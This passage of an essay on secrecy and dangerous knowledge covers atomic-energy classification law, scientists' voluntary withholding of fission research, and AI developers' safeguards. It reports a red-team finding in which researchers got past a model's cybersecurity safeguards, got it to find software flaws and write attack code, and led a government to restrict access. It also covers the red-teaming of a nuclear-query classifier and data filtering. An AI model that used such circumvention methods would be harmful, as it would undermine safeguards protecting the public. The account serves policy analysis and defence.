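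Cheh cites an earlier account by Enrico Fermi, who described in 1949 how secrecy affected teaching. Fermi was teaching a nuclear physics course at the University of Chicago and had a fair idea of what was secret, but he still avoided the subject of atomic energy because a student might ask something he was not allowed to answer. He suspected that less basic science was secret than people believed, but nobody knew "exactly where the wall begins", so they kept well back from it.

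The Act does mention classification guides, but they are "for the guidance of those in the atomic energy program" (*42 U.S.C. § 2162*). The only list of declassified information that Cheh could find in 1979 was more than six years old, and the Energy Department acknowledged that it was obsolete.

Officials have a reason not to publish better guides, since a guide precise enough to warn an outsider would also show a weapons designer which details mattered. The armed services had the same problem with patents, and classified the list the Patent Office used to decide which applications to show them. The Energy Department's predecessor gave the Patent Office an unclassified list in 1976, but it was extremely broad, covering every kind of fission reactor and even equipment that used radioactive sources for food processing or pest control. An inventor could not tell from it which of the applications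 the agency wanted to see would be kept secret.

Repeating information from a document on a library shelf may still be legally risky. Cheh argued that the Department of Energy had no power to reclassify anything it had declassified, including the weapons reports found at Los Alamos during the *Progressive* case. Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, agreed in June 1980 that a proper declassification was probably final, but he did not extend this to documents released through clerical error. A reader cannot tell whether a document was properly declassified or released by mistake.

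Getting clearance before publishing doesn't always protect a writer. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article on nuclear weapons policy that reviewers had initially cleared, but officials then said it contained classified information. Doyle later lost his job, which some people saw as retaliation. Aftergood (2014), in *Energy Dept to Review Classification Standards for Clarity*, reported that the Energy Department had promised to look for ambiguities in its classification standards.

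Defenders of the rule can answer that Judge Warren did not find the Act too vague, and that the Act's knowledge requirement protects people who make honest mistakes. They can also cite the government's 1972 notice to researchers on isotope separation, which FAS describes. It promised them "appropriate classification and reporting guidance" once they reported a working method.

These replies make it unlikely that anyone will go to prison by accident. They don't answer Fermi's objection, because a cautious person stops talking long before a prosecutor has to prove anything. In 1967, after critics said the categories in the Atomic Energy Commission's access rules were too vague to support criminal penalties, the Commission proposed applying those rules only to people whose data came from government-connected work. But its staff resisted sharper definitions for fear of loopholes, so the vagueness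 was partly deliberate. The critics' complaint that the rules don't give people fair notice of what is forbidden still holds, especially for people who have never worked with the government.

### Judging weapons policy

The main historical example in *Born Secret* is the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. On October 30, 1949, scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission reported on whether the United States should try to build the weapon. James Conant and several others wrote that its destructive power would have no inherent limit and that nobody should ever produce it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The government kept the report secret until 1974.

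DeVolpi and colleagues think that a public debate might have delayed the decision without endangering the country, and that secrecy deprived the world of a chance to ban the weapon by treaty. This is speculation, and voters frightened by the first Soviet atomic bomb, which had been news for only weeks, might have demanded the hydrogen bomb sooner. But the passages DeVolpi and colleagues quote are moral and strategic arguments, which voters could have weighed without learning anything about how to build the weapon.

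Warren's good answer to Morland was that the public can debate nuclear policy without the technical details. But that answer does not apply to 1949, when the government kept the policy debate itself secret.

Secrecy can also hide a program from citizens better than from a rival. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that Fermi and other leading physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the United States had made its nuclear research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb without delay. Most Americans learned of the project more than three years later, from the news about Hiroshima. The House Committee on Government Operations took this story from the historian David Holloway.

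One of the strongest objections to Morland's article came from his own side. George Stanford, a coauthor of *Born Secret*, telephoned Sam Day before the government had acted publicly. Stanford worried that the article would make the hydrogen bomb seem less mysterious and might prompt research that nobody would have started otherwise. Day was not persuaded because he did not believe that mystique held back any capable government. Neither could prove his view. Stanford's worry does not, however, apply to an article about budgets, accidents or strategy.

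The public has a stronger claim to information about reactors than about bombs, and the Act covers both. Cochran, in *Secrecy and nuclear power*, asked how people could assess the risks of nuclear power if the government withheld information about it. Congress had stated in the Act that technical information should circulate freely enough to allow criticism and public understanding. Cheh thought the definition of Restricted Data could conceivably cover even daily news reports on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

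The Energy Department's rules now presume that most information on civilian reactors does not need secrecy, so this problem is smaller than it was. But officials made that change by regulation and could reverse it the same way. The argument from public debate is therefore strong against a rule that covers "all data", and much weaker against one limited to weapon designs.

### Why officials withhold too much

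Cheh argued that officials overclassify because "it is always easier to explain caution than it is to justify liberality." An official who releases something harmful can't take it back, but if the official withholds something harmless, a colleague can always review it later, and few outsiders will know about the mistake.

Every secrecy system is biased toward withholding information, but the born secret rule strengthens that bias because information stays secret if officials do nothing. Cheh also found that the department would open an area of research only if the chance of producing classified information there was "essentially zero". There was also so much to review that even diligent officials could only review it hastily and late.

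Restricted Data also does not expire. President Carter's 1978 order set time limits for ordinary secrets, usually six years and at most twenty for American documents. A clause in a House bill for the 1954 Act would have ended the secrecy of Restricted Data after three years unless officials found that national defense still required it, but Congress left the clause out.

The government filed twenty-five patent applications for wartime bomb inventions between 1944 and 1946 and kept them in sealed packages. When the Energy Department reviewed the contents in 1979, it decided that all twenty-five were still Restricted Data, despite three decades of scientific progress. This may have been right, since the inventions were for weapons.

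Ordinary military secrecy, which would continue even if the born secret rule were repealed, can produce stranger results. A Michigan company made classified radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft, and by June 1970 it had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap. Destroying this and other waste tiles would have cost the Air Force about $650,000, and the melted residue would have made the furnace classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until 1975.

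A better defense than pointing to other agencies is that one of the two mistakes is irreversible, so it is sensible for officials to take more care to avoid it. Cheh also credited the department with declassifying thousands of documents and freeing whole areas of research. The department's current rules favor openness when there is significant doubt, which is close to what critics wanted. But those rules help only when someone brings the information to the department's classification director. Until then the Act keeps it secret, so the criticism applies more to the statute than to the people who now administer it.

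### A broad rule, seldom enforced

The magazine called the Act's secrecy provision "astonishingly broad and vague and sweeping", a description Knoll repeated after the case. Cheh thought section 224(b) could cover a public discussion of how well the weapons program worked, or a study of atomic bombing survivors. Prosecutors have shown no interest in such cases, but critics see this as part of the problem, because when a law covers far more than anyone intends to punish, officials decide who gets into trouble. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, said in 1979 that the Act had lent itself to "selective and capricious" use.

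Writing separately in the House Committee on Government Operations' report, Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that distinguished government scientists had published most of the weapons information then in print. He named three men, including George Rathjens, the political scientist who had given Morland's draft to the Energy Department. Charles Hansen had already complained of this double standard in his letter.

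The department seemed to pay particular attention to its own critics. It kept the four Argonne physicists' letter to Senator Glenn classified until March 19, 1980, the day before a House hearing on the case. According to McCloskey, it also classified a memo that two Livermore physicists had sent to the regents of the University of California about declassifying a fusion program. All six scientists believed the department was using secrecy for political purposes. They were not neutral, and their documents may have contained real secrets, but outsiders could not check because the department they had criticized also decided what was secret.

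A threat of prosecution can do harm even without a trial. For almost a year after the *Progressive* case collapsed, the scientists did not know whether they would face charges. *The Progressive* had to pay its own legal expenses of about $250,000. McCloskey called the result "a rule of men, not of law".

The Energy Department told the House subcommittee in June 1980 that the Act had worked, since two courts had issued the orders the department wanted. It blamed "unfortunate factual developments" for newspapers printing the material anyway. It also said that the born secret rule was as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War. Fygi stressed the government's restraint, saying his staff could recall only one case in fourteen years in which the department or its predecessors had sponsored a secrecy order on a private invention that contained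 no Restricted Data.

People can usually read a criminal law and see roughly where they stand, even though prosecutors have discretion in enforcing it. That is harder under the born secret rule, because one department decides what is secret, asks for the prosecution, and can release the same information when that suits its case, as it did in the *Progressive* affidavits. Restraint in enforcement is better than zeal, and the public notice that the 1998 rule requires makes quiet pressure harder to apply. But neither narrows the statute, so this argument is stronger than the department's replies to it.

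### "Born free"

In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of the New York City Bar Association, proposed to Congress an alternative in which atomic information would be "born free" unless it fell into specific categories defined by Congress, such as the manufacture and use of weapons, or the Commission found that publishing it would be harmful. He noted that the country did not impose such secrecy on chemistry, electronics or the aircraft industry, although its security depended on them too.

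A panel that advised Congress on peaceful uses of atomic energy reached a similar view in 1956. It wanted to limit the born secret rule to weapons and protect everything else through ordinary classification. K. E. Fields, the Commission's general manager, replied that this would take decisions away from a civilian agency and let the Defense Department decide for itself whether the reactor technology it developed should stay secret. His objection is serious because a looser rule applied by a more secretive department might release less information.

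Both proposals left weapon designs secret from the moment they were created. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, went further in 1980. He favored exempting information that was already public, judged by how widely it was known, whether or not an official had declassified it. He told the House subcommittee that the government cannot make material secret again once it is public.

In its December 1980 report, the House Committee on Government Operations made findings and recommendations on patents and cryptography but expressly reserved them on Restricted Data, so it did not choose among these ideas. The committee did say that its inquiry cast doubt on the fitness and fairness of classification practices, and that the Energy Department might be left with a "virtually unenforceable" Act. But it wanted to read the court papers before judging the *Progressive* case, and promised a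 further report once it had. A settlement in September 1980 had released about 95 percent of the secret filings, too late for the committee to use them. Judge Warren put most of the rest into a new category he created, "sensitive data", which for five years people could look at but not quote.

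## The case for narrow withholding by agreement and controlled access

A middle view accepts that some knowledge, such as weapon designs, should stay secret, but rejects a law that makes it secret automatically. On this view, the people who hold dangerous knowledge should agree to withhold it for a limited time, while sharing it with others who need it. Physicists tried this before the Atomic Energy Act, and some AI companies now do something similar.

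### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933, when he wondered whether a chain reaction could release the energy in atomic nuclei. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) draws on Szilard's papers and interviews with other physicists to reconstruct what followed. Szilard patented his idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction would never work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. Some also suspected that he wanted the patent to make money.

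After news of nuclear fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, and Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking precautions. Judge Warren made the same argument as Szilard forty years later, when he cited a "disparity of risk."

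On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. In *The Intellectual Migration* he remembered asking physicists in England, France and America to discuss the subject privately, and to publish nothing if fission released the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Weart describes the letter as more tentative, mainly warning Joliot that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French team assumed Szilard had given up, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

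The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for withholding the papers, and Fermi reluctantly went along with the majority. When the French result appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also expected Joliot to change his mind, since the Americans could read French results without publishing their own.

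On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until publication was safe. Manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The main thing still missing was French consent.

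Joliot's final cable, in early April, said "my opinion is to publish now". The American government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributed his refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke the pact. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. The team had also seen an American press report wrongly suggesting that a group in Washington had already published their discovery, and they doubted that manuscripts passing among four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

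Most of these were good reasons to doubt the pact, but the refusal had serious consequences. Columbia released its papers, and on April 22 the French published their estimate of the crucial number. The French paper prompted scientists in Germany to write to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist to warn his own government. Weart concludes that it set off official research programs in both countries. Secrecy might only have delayed those programs, since German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists could eventually have measured the number themselves.

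### Breit's review committee

When war began that September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his paper on nuclear reactors. He also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists for withheld papers, because they needed publications to establish themselves. The government's uranium committee showed little interest. Admiral Harold Bowen, an observer at its April 27 meeting, suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

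Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a way to organize this through the National Research Council, a body that advises the government on science. (The official history dates his proposal to April 1940, Weart to around the beginning of June.) As chairman of a subcommittee on uranium, Breit wrote to journal editors and proposed a voluntary procedure:

1. Editors would send papers on fission to his committee before printing them.
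2. The committee would circulate the papers by mail for comment and release the harmless ones.
3. It would withhold the sensitive ones and share them with a limited number of researchers.
4. The authors would eventually publish, with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit.

Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part, and no law required anyone to comply.

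The plan succeeded partly because German armies were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the physics laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Authors also gave up less than they would have under permanent secrecy, because they kept their claim to priority. For example, Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper that might have pointed German scientists to an easier route to a bomb, and it appeared in 1946 with its 1940 date of receipt. The plan also required the cooperation of only a few journals, since nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*.

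Even so, on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a result by two Berkeley scientists that supplied the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission; they had not refused to cooperate. Voluntary withholding depends on scientists recognizing which of their own results are dangerous, and they don't always do so.

### The graphite measurement

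The best-known success of the voluntary system was keeping secret a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, made the measurement at Columbia in the spring of 1940, and it showed that graphite, a form of carbon, was suitable for a reactor. Fermi "really lost his temper" when Szilard asked him not to publish. He kept the number secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked him to.

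German scientists measured the same property later that year, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart wrote that publication might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Quist thought it might have made the German program significantly different.

Later historians have given the number less weight. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how another German physicist traced the bad result to impurities. Army officials still preferred heavy water because they thought graphite of the necessary purity would cost too much. On this account, the American paper would have confirmed something that German officials already had reason to believe. It also would not have supplied the money and factories for a bomb, which the German authorities decided in 1942 not to commit. Withholding the paper probably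 denied Germany a useful confirmation, but it is unlikely to have decided who got the bomb.

The secrecy also hindered Germany's enemies. French scientists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart thought the Columbia result could have redirected their work too. Under Szilard's 1939 plan, they would have received that result in manuscript.

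### Information hazards and high fences

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of problem an "information hazard", a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his types apply to the nuclear cases. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as the idea that a chain reaction is possible. An "attention hazard" arises when someone draws attention to information that is already available, as the government did when it sued *The Progressive*.

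The distinctions matter because withholding works better for some of the three than for others. A committee can hold back a measurement, but it can do much less about an idea that physicists in several countries have already had. Withholding can also attract attention, as it did when G. N. Flyorov inferred the American bomb project after noticing that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

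Bostrom did not conclude that dangerous knowledge should generally be secret. He also described a "norm hazard", the risk that exceptions to a valuable social norm will weaken it, and thought this might be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry. Fermi's objection in 1939 was of this kind, because he considered publication basic to scientific morality.

In 1995 a National Research Council committee applied a similar idea to government secrets, after the Energy Department asked it to review classification during a campaign for greater openness. *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification Policy and Practice* recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning that the government should strictly protect a small, clearly defined body of information and release most of the rest. This concentrates guards and reviewers on the secrets that matter. It also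 makes the remaining restrictions easier to take seriously. Justice Stewart had made the same point in the Pentagon Papers case, writing that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified".

The committee was advising a department that enforces the Atomic Energy Act, so its advice does not show that voluntary secrecy is enough. The advice supports the middle view's claim that withholding should be narrow, but leaves open who should impose the restrictions.

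### One model in two versions

Leading AI developers' own rules forbid customers to use their models to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the developers train the models to refuse requests for help with this. Anthropic has long used automatic filters, called classifiers, to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It has also developed a classifier for nuclear questions with the Energy Department.

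On June 9, 2026, Anthropic went further and released a single underlying model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model answered instead and the user received a notice. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

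Like Breit's system, this gives a limited group of researchers the full result and outsiders something less. But a committee can read the whole paper before deciding, while a classifier has to judge a request before anyone knows how the user will use the answer. The same question about a virus can come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

Because Anthropic wanted to release Claude Fable 5 quickly, it at first sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. It admitted that these safeguards were overly broad, though on average they affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A company can evidently overreach as badly as a statute that covers "all data". But Anthropic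 narrowed its restriction in two months, whereas Congress has left the definition of Restricted Data broad since 1954.

In November 2026, Anthropic again offered one model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programs.

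### The order that cut off whole models

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 took the opposite approach. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees and did not specify the security concern. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., three days after the launch, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters reported the order in *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) drew on AFP and other agencies to confirm both the order and its end on June 30.

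Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found they could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, so anyone with access to them could check it.

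If the finding is right, the order withheld only knowledge that was available elsewhere, and it deprived users of all the model's harmless help. Nationality was also a poor guide to danger or need. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but barred the security team of a hospital in an allied country. Szilard's plan had also sorted people by country, but it covered a few laboratories whose staff he mostly knew or could reach through friends.

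The government had one reasonable argument for a broad order, which was that no narrower remedy was ready that evening. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The general restriction lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and ended with a filter aimed at the specific problem.

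On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The comparison explains why a government might want to control a whole model, as it controls a bomb. But it poorly fits a model that millions of people use for ordinary work, and it fits the Restricted Data rule even less well, because that rule controls information about bombs rather than the bombs themselves.

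### When someone declines, and who decides

Joliot's refusal exposed the main weakness of voluntary restraint: one capable party can defeat it. The others then have the drawbacks of silence without its benefit, so they have good reason to publish too, as Columbia did. AI developers face the same problem. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that had no part in Anthropic's arrangements, was one of the models that matched Fable on the flaws in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's test, a safeguard is useful when the model would otherwise give an attacker serious help that other sources could not. Fewer safeguards meet that test as competitors catch up, so a company should expect to revise its list of withheld subjects often.

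Voluntary restraint can also turn into government control. In June 1940, the month Breit's committee took shape, President Roosevelt approved a new body of civilian scientists to work on weapons. Its leaders required secrecy pledges from chief investigators and gave each person only the information they needed for their task. Quist explains that they did this partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The Army later took over the bomb project and tightened the rules, and Congress made them permanent in 1946. The physicists had promised to publish eventually, but by then the government controlled that decision.

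The agreement that ended the June order was not entirely voluntary either. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had promised, including reports of malicious activity and cooperation on future models, and warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "optimal". The centrifuge companies of the 1960s were in a similar position. Still, a negotiated arrangement can cover a few specified risks and be revised as those risks change, which is harder to do with a statute.

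The other serious objection is that private firms decide who needs dangerous knowledge. On Breit's committee, physicists judged other physicists' papers, but Anthropic judges its own customers and has commercial interests in the result. Its filter against copying, for example, may keep dangerous abilities away from developers with weaker safeguards, but it also protects the company from competitors. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to detect misuse, so even an approved researcher has to accept some monitoring.

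The Atomic Energy Act at least puts such decisions in the hands of officials who answer to Congress and the courts. A company is much less accountable to an applicant it rejects. But the applicant can go to another company, use a weaker model or do the work by hand, and none of these is a crime. The harm from a mistaken refusal is therefore usually smaller than under the Act, though it will grow if the strongest models become necessary for serious research. Government auditors or an independent appeals panel could reduce that harm without making any idea secret by law. They would also need to consider people outside institutions, because Anthropic invites organizations to apply for Mythos 5.2, which leaves no obvious way for a self-taught researcher like John Coster-Mullen to get access.

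## Whether weapon-specific knowledge can be marked off from the rest

Withholding dangerous knowledge requires first deciding which knowledge is dangerous. In 1945 Congress considered using a single distinction for nuclear energy, but gave it up within months. Officials then spent half a century sorting the information item by item, and AI developers are now trying to do similar sorting with software.

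### How Restricted Data shrank

Senator McMahon's first bill separated "basic scientific information" from "related technical information", but according to Quist the line between them proved difficult to draw. Congress came to see atomic science, atomic power and atomic weapons as largely inseparable, so it controlled all three. Fermi's 1940 graphite measurement, for example, was both basic science and reactor engineering.

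While Congress struggled with a definition, a committee of scientists was already sorting the same knowledge by topic. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had asked Richard Tolman, a dean at the California Institute of Technology, to work out what the government could release. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), Groves accepted the committee's guide, which came out in March 1946, months before the Atomic Energy Act became law. The first releases were cautious and included what the government had already disclosed in its official history of the project and results that scientists outside the project had already published. American, British and Canadian officials met in 1947 to revise the guide, and in 2001 the department still based its list on the committee's outline of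 topics.

Access to civilian reactor technology began to widen in the 1950s. The 1954 Act made declassification easier, and from April 1955 companies could get permits to see secret data on civil uses of atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission also created a limited clearance for the less sensitive material, then called the "gray areas".

As of 1955, the government had declassified only its interest in fusion reactors and where the work was being done. In 1959 it declassified the whole program, but ten years later the Atomic Energy Commission still treated KMS Industries' work on laser fusion as secret.

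The next big reduction came after the Cold War. The Energy Department published its first list of past declassifications in June 1994, and its Fundamental Classification Policy Review later added many new ones. The department's 1998 rules named fourteen areas that officials should presume open and six they should presume secret. After that the pace fell. The last edition of the list, from 2002, became public only because the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the FAS page *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*. Later decisions in the FAS archive are narrower, such as one from 2004 on the strategic warheads deployed at the end of 2003.

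By 2001 most information about civilian power reactors was open, but uranium enrichment was not, even though power stations need enriched fuel. The department had released general descriptions of how its plants produced nuclear material, but not production figures that would reveal details of the weapons stockpile. It had also confirmed that weapons have certain safety features. So the boundary often fell within a subject, between a general statement and the details behind it. The department warned that even the open areas might include information that had to stay secret because of its connection with weapons, nuclear materials or ship propulsion.

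The nuclear record therefore shows that people can separate weapon-specific knowledge from the rest, at least roughly, if they know the secrets and have decades to do it. In 1980 Eric Fygi, the Energy Department lawyer, wrote in a letter reprinted in the Congressional Serial Set that deciding whether a piece of information could safely be released was "highly judgmental", so the department left it to officials at the level of assistant secretary or above. Subordinates then applied the decision to thousands of documents, which was largely technical work. Software might take over that technical work, but an AI company still needs somebody who knows what is secret to decide what can be released.

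### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic got that help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of them. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

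The NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, which Anthropic generated from NNSA examples. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

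The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that it labeled the other 5.2 percent of concerning prompts as benign.

These figures also imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, if every error was a missed concerning prompt and the misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts. In a set of about 300, that leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. In real traffic, harmless prompts far outnumber concerning ones, since almost nobody asks a chatbot about weapon design.

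Suppose a million conversations include ten concerning ones. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 999,990.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False flags in a million conversations | Share of all flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the test | 0 | All |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About half |
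| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 25 | 40,000 | About 1 in 4,000 |

The last row applies the classifier's overall accuracy of 96 percent to both kinds of conversation, as someone might who had heard only that figure. It assumes more false alarms than the test found, since all the classifier's errors there were misses. But 80 harmless prompts are too few to rule out such a rate. By a common statistical rule of thumb, no errors in 80 tries is compatible with a true error rate of almost 4 percent. To show that false alarms are rarer than 1 in 100,000, the partners would need about 300,000 harmless conversations without a single false flag.

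Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of its real traffic, and this time it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second automatic step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said that the classifier performed well overall but published no error rates for real traffic with these results, so the table's middle rows are still guesses. A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a second automatic check, but much more if it cuts off a student or leads to a report to the government.

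Anthropic planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

Gault (2025) asked that October, in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, whether the company's plan would work. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the classifier protects very little. She called the company's promise a magic trick and security theater, according to the AI Now Institute. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to protect.

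This is a good objection to any claim that the filter has already stopped a bomb, but a weaker reason not to build the filter. Anthropic says it is concerned about what models may be able to provide as they become more capable, and a model does not need access to a secret to work it out, just as Howard Morland did not. The NNSA testers are best placed to say whether Claude's answers were ever worth guarding, since they spent a year examining them, but much of what they know is classified. The public therefore has a measure of how well the filter sorts prompts, but not of how much harm it prevents.

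### Removing knowledge before training

A classifier works only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Their experiments have used stand-ins such as biology, medicine and Spanish instead of nuclear weapons knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several small models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The researchers wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and tested for it with an existing set of multiple-choice questions. Experts had written these questions to be close to the dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves.

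Their filter had two stages. A program first checked every document against a keyword list and cleared more than 90 percent of the documents without further review. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labeled examples, then classified the rest as safe to keep or not. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords caught, or 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, keywords alone would have removed 9.36 percent of documents, but the second stage cleared nearly half of those as harmless, so the two-stage filter removed only 4.96 percent.

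The unfiltered model could answer many of the biology questions, but the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after their initial training.

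O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount of retraining in absolute terms. Someone who can do a little of it can probably do more. They think the main obstacle would be finding good material, since the documents and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would be harder to assemble. They also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, but this gave no clear benefit, and some of the filtered models' scores went up.

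The filtered models could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the summary of a particular biology paper, and the filtered models answered well when given that summary. A separate technique, which disrupts a model's internal handling of dangerous material, prevented this, but no defense withstood retraining and supplied documents together.

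The researchers reply that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when one document contains the answer, but less so when many documents disagree, as Judge Warren found of the public sources on the hydrogen bomb. A model that reads them all and picks the right one adds a great deal, even if its training data included nothing on the subject.

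A company that hosts its own model could use this weakness by training one model without the dangerous material and giving trusted users access to that material in a separate library. This would be another way to serve approved researchers and the general public differently, as Anthropic does with its two versions of Claude.

### Sentences, documents and labels

Removing whole documents is a crude method, because a dangerous passage may be a few lines in a harmless article. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes an experiment on documents from a collection that other researchers had assembled for its hazardous biology. Only 40.5 percent of the sentences scored above the hazard threshold. The experimenters put a marker before those sentences and trained the model to refuse questions on the subject when the marker was missing.

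The Energy Department faced the same problem with paper documents. It distinguishes information from documents, and a secret report normally contains much that is not secret. Officials can release the report once they have deleted every classified item.

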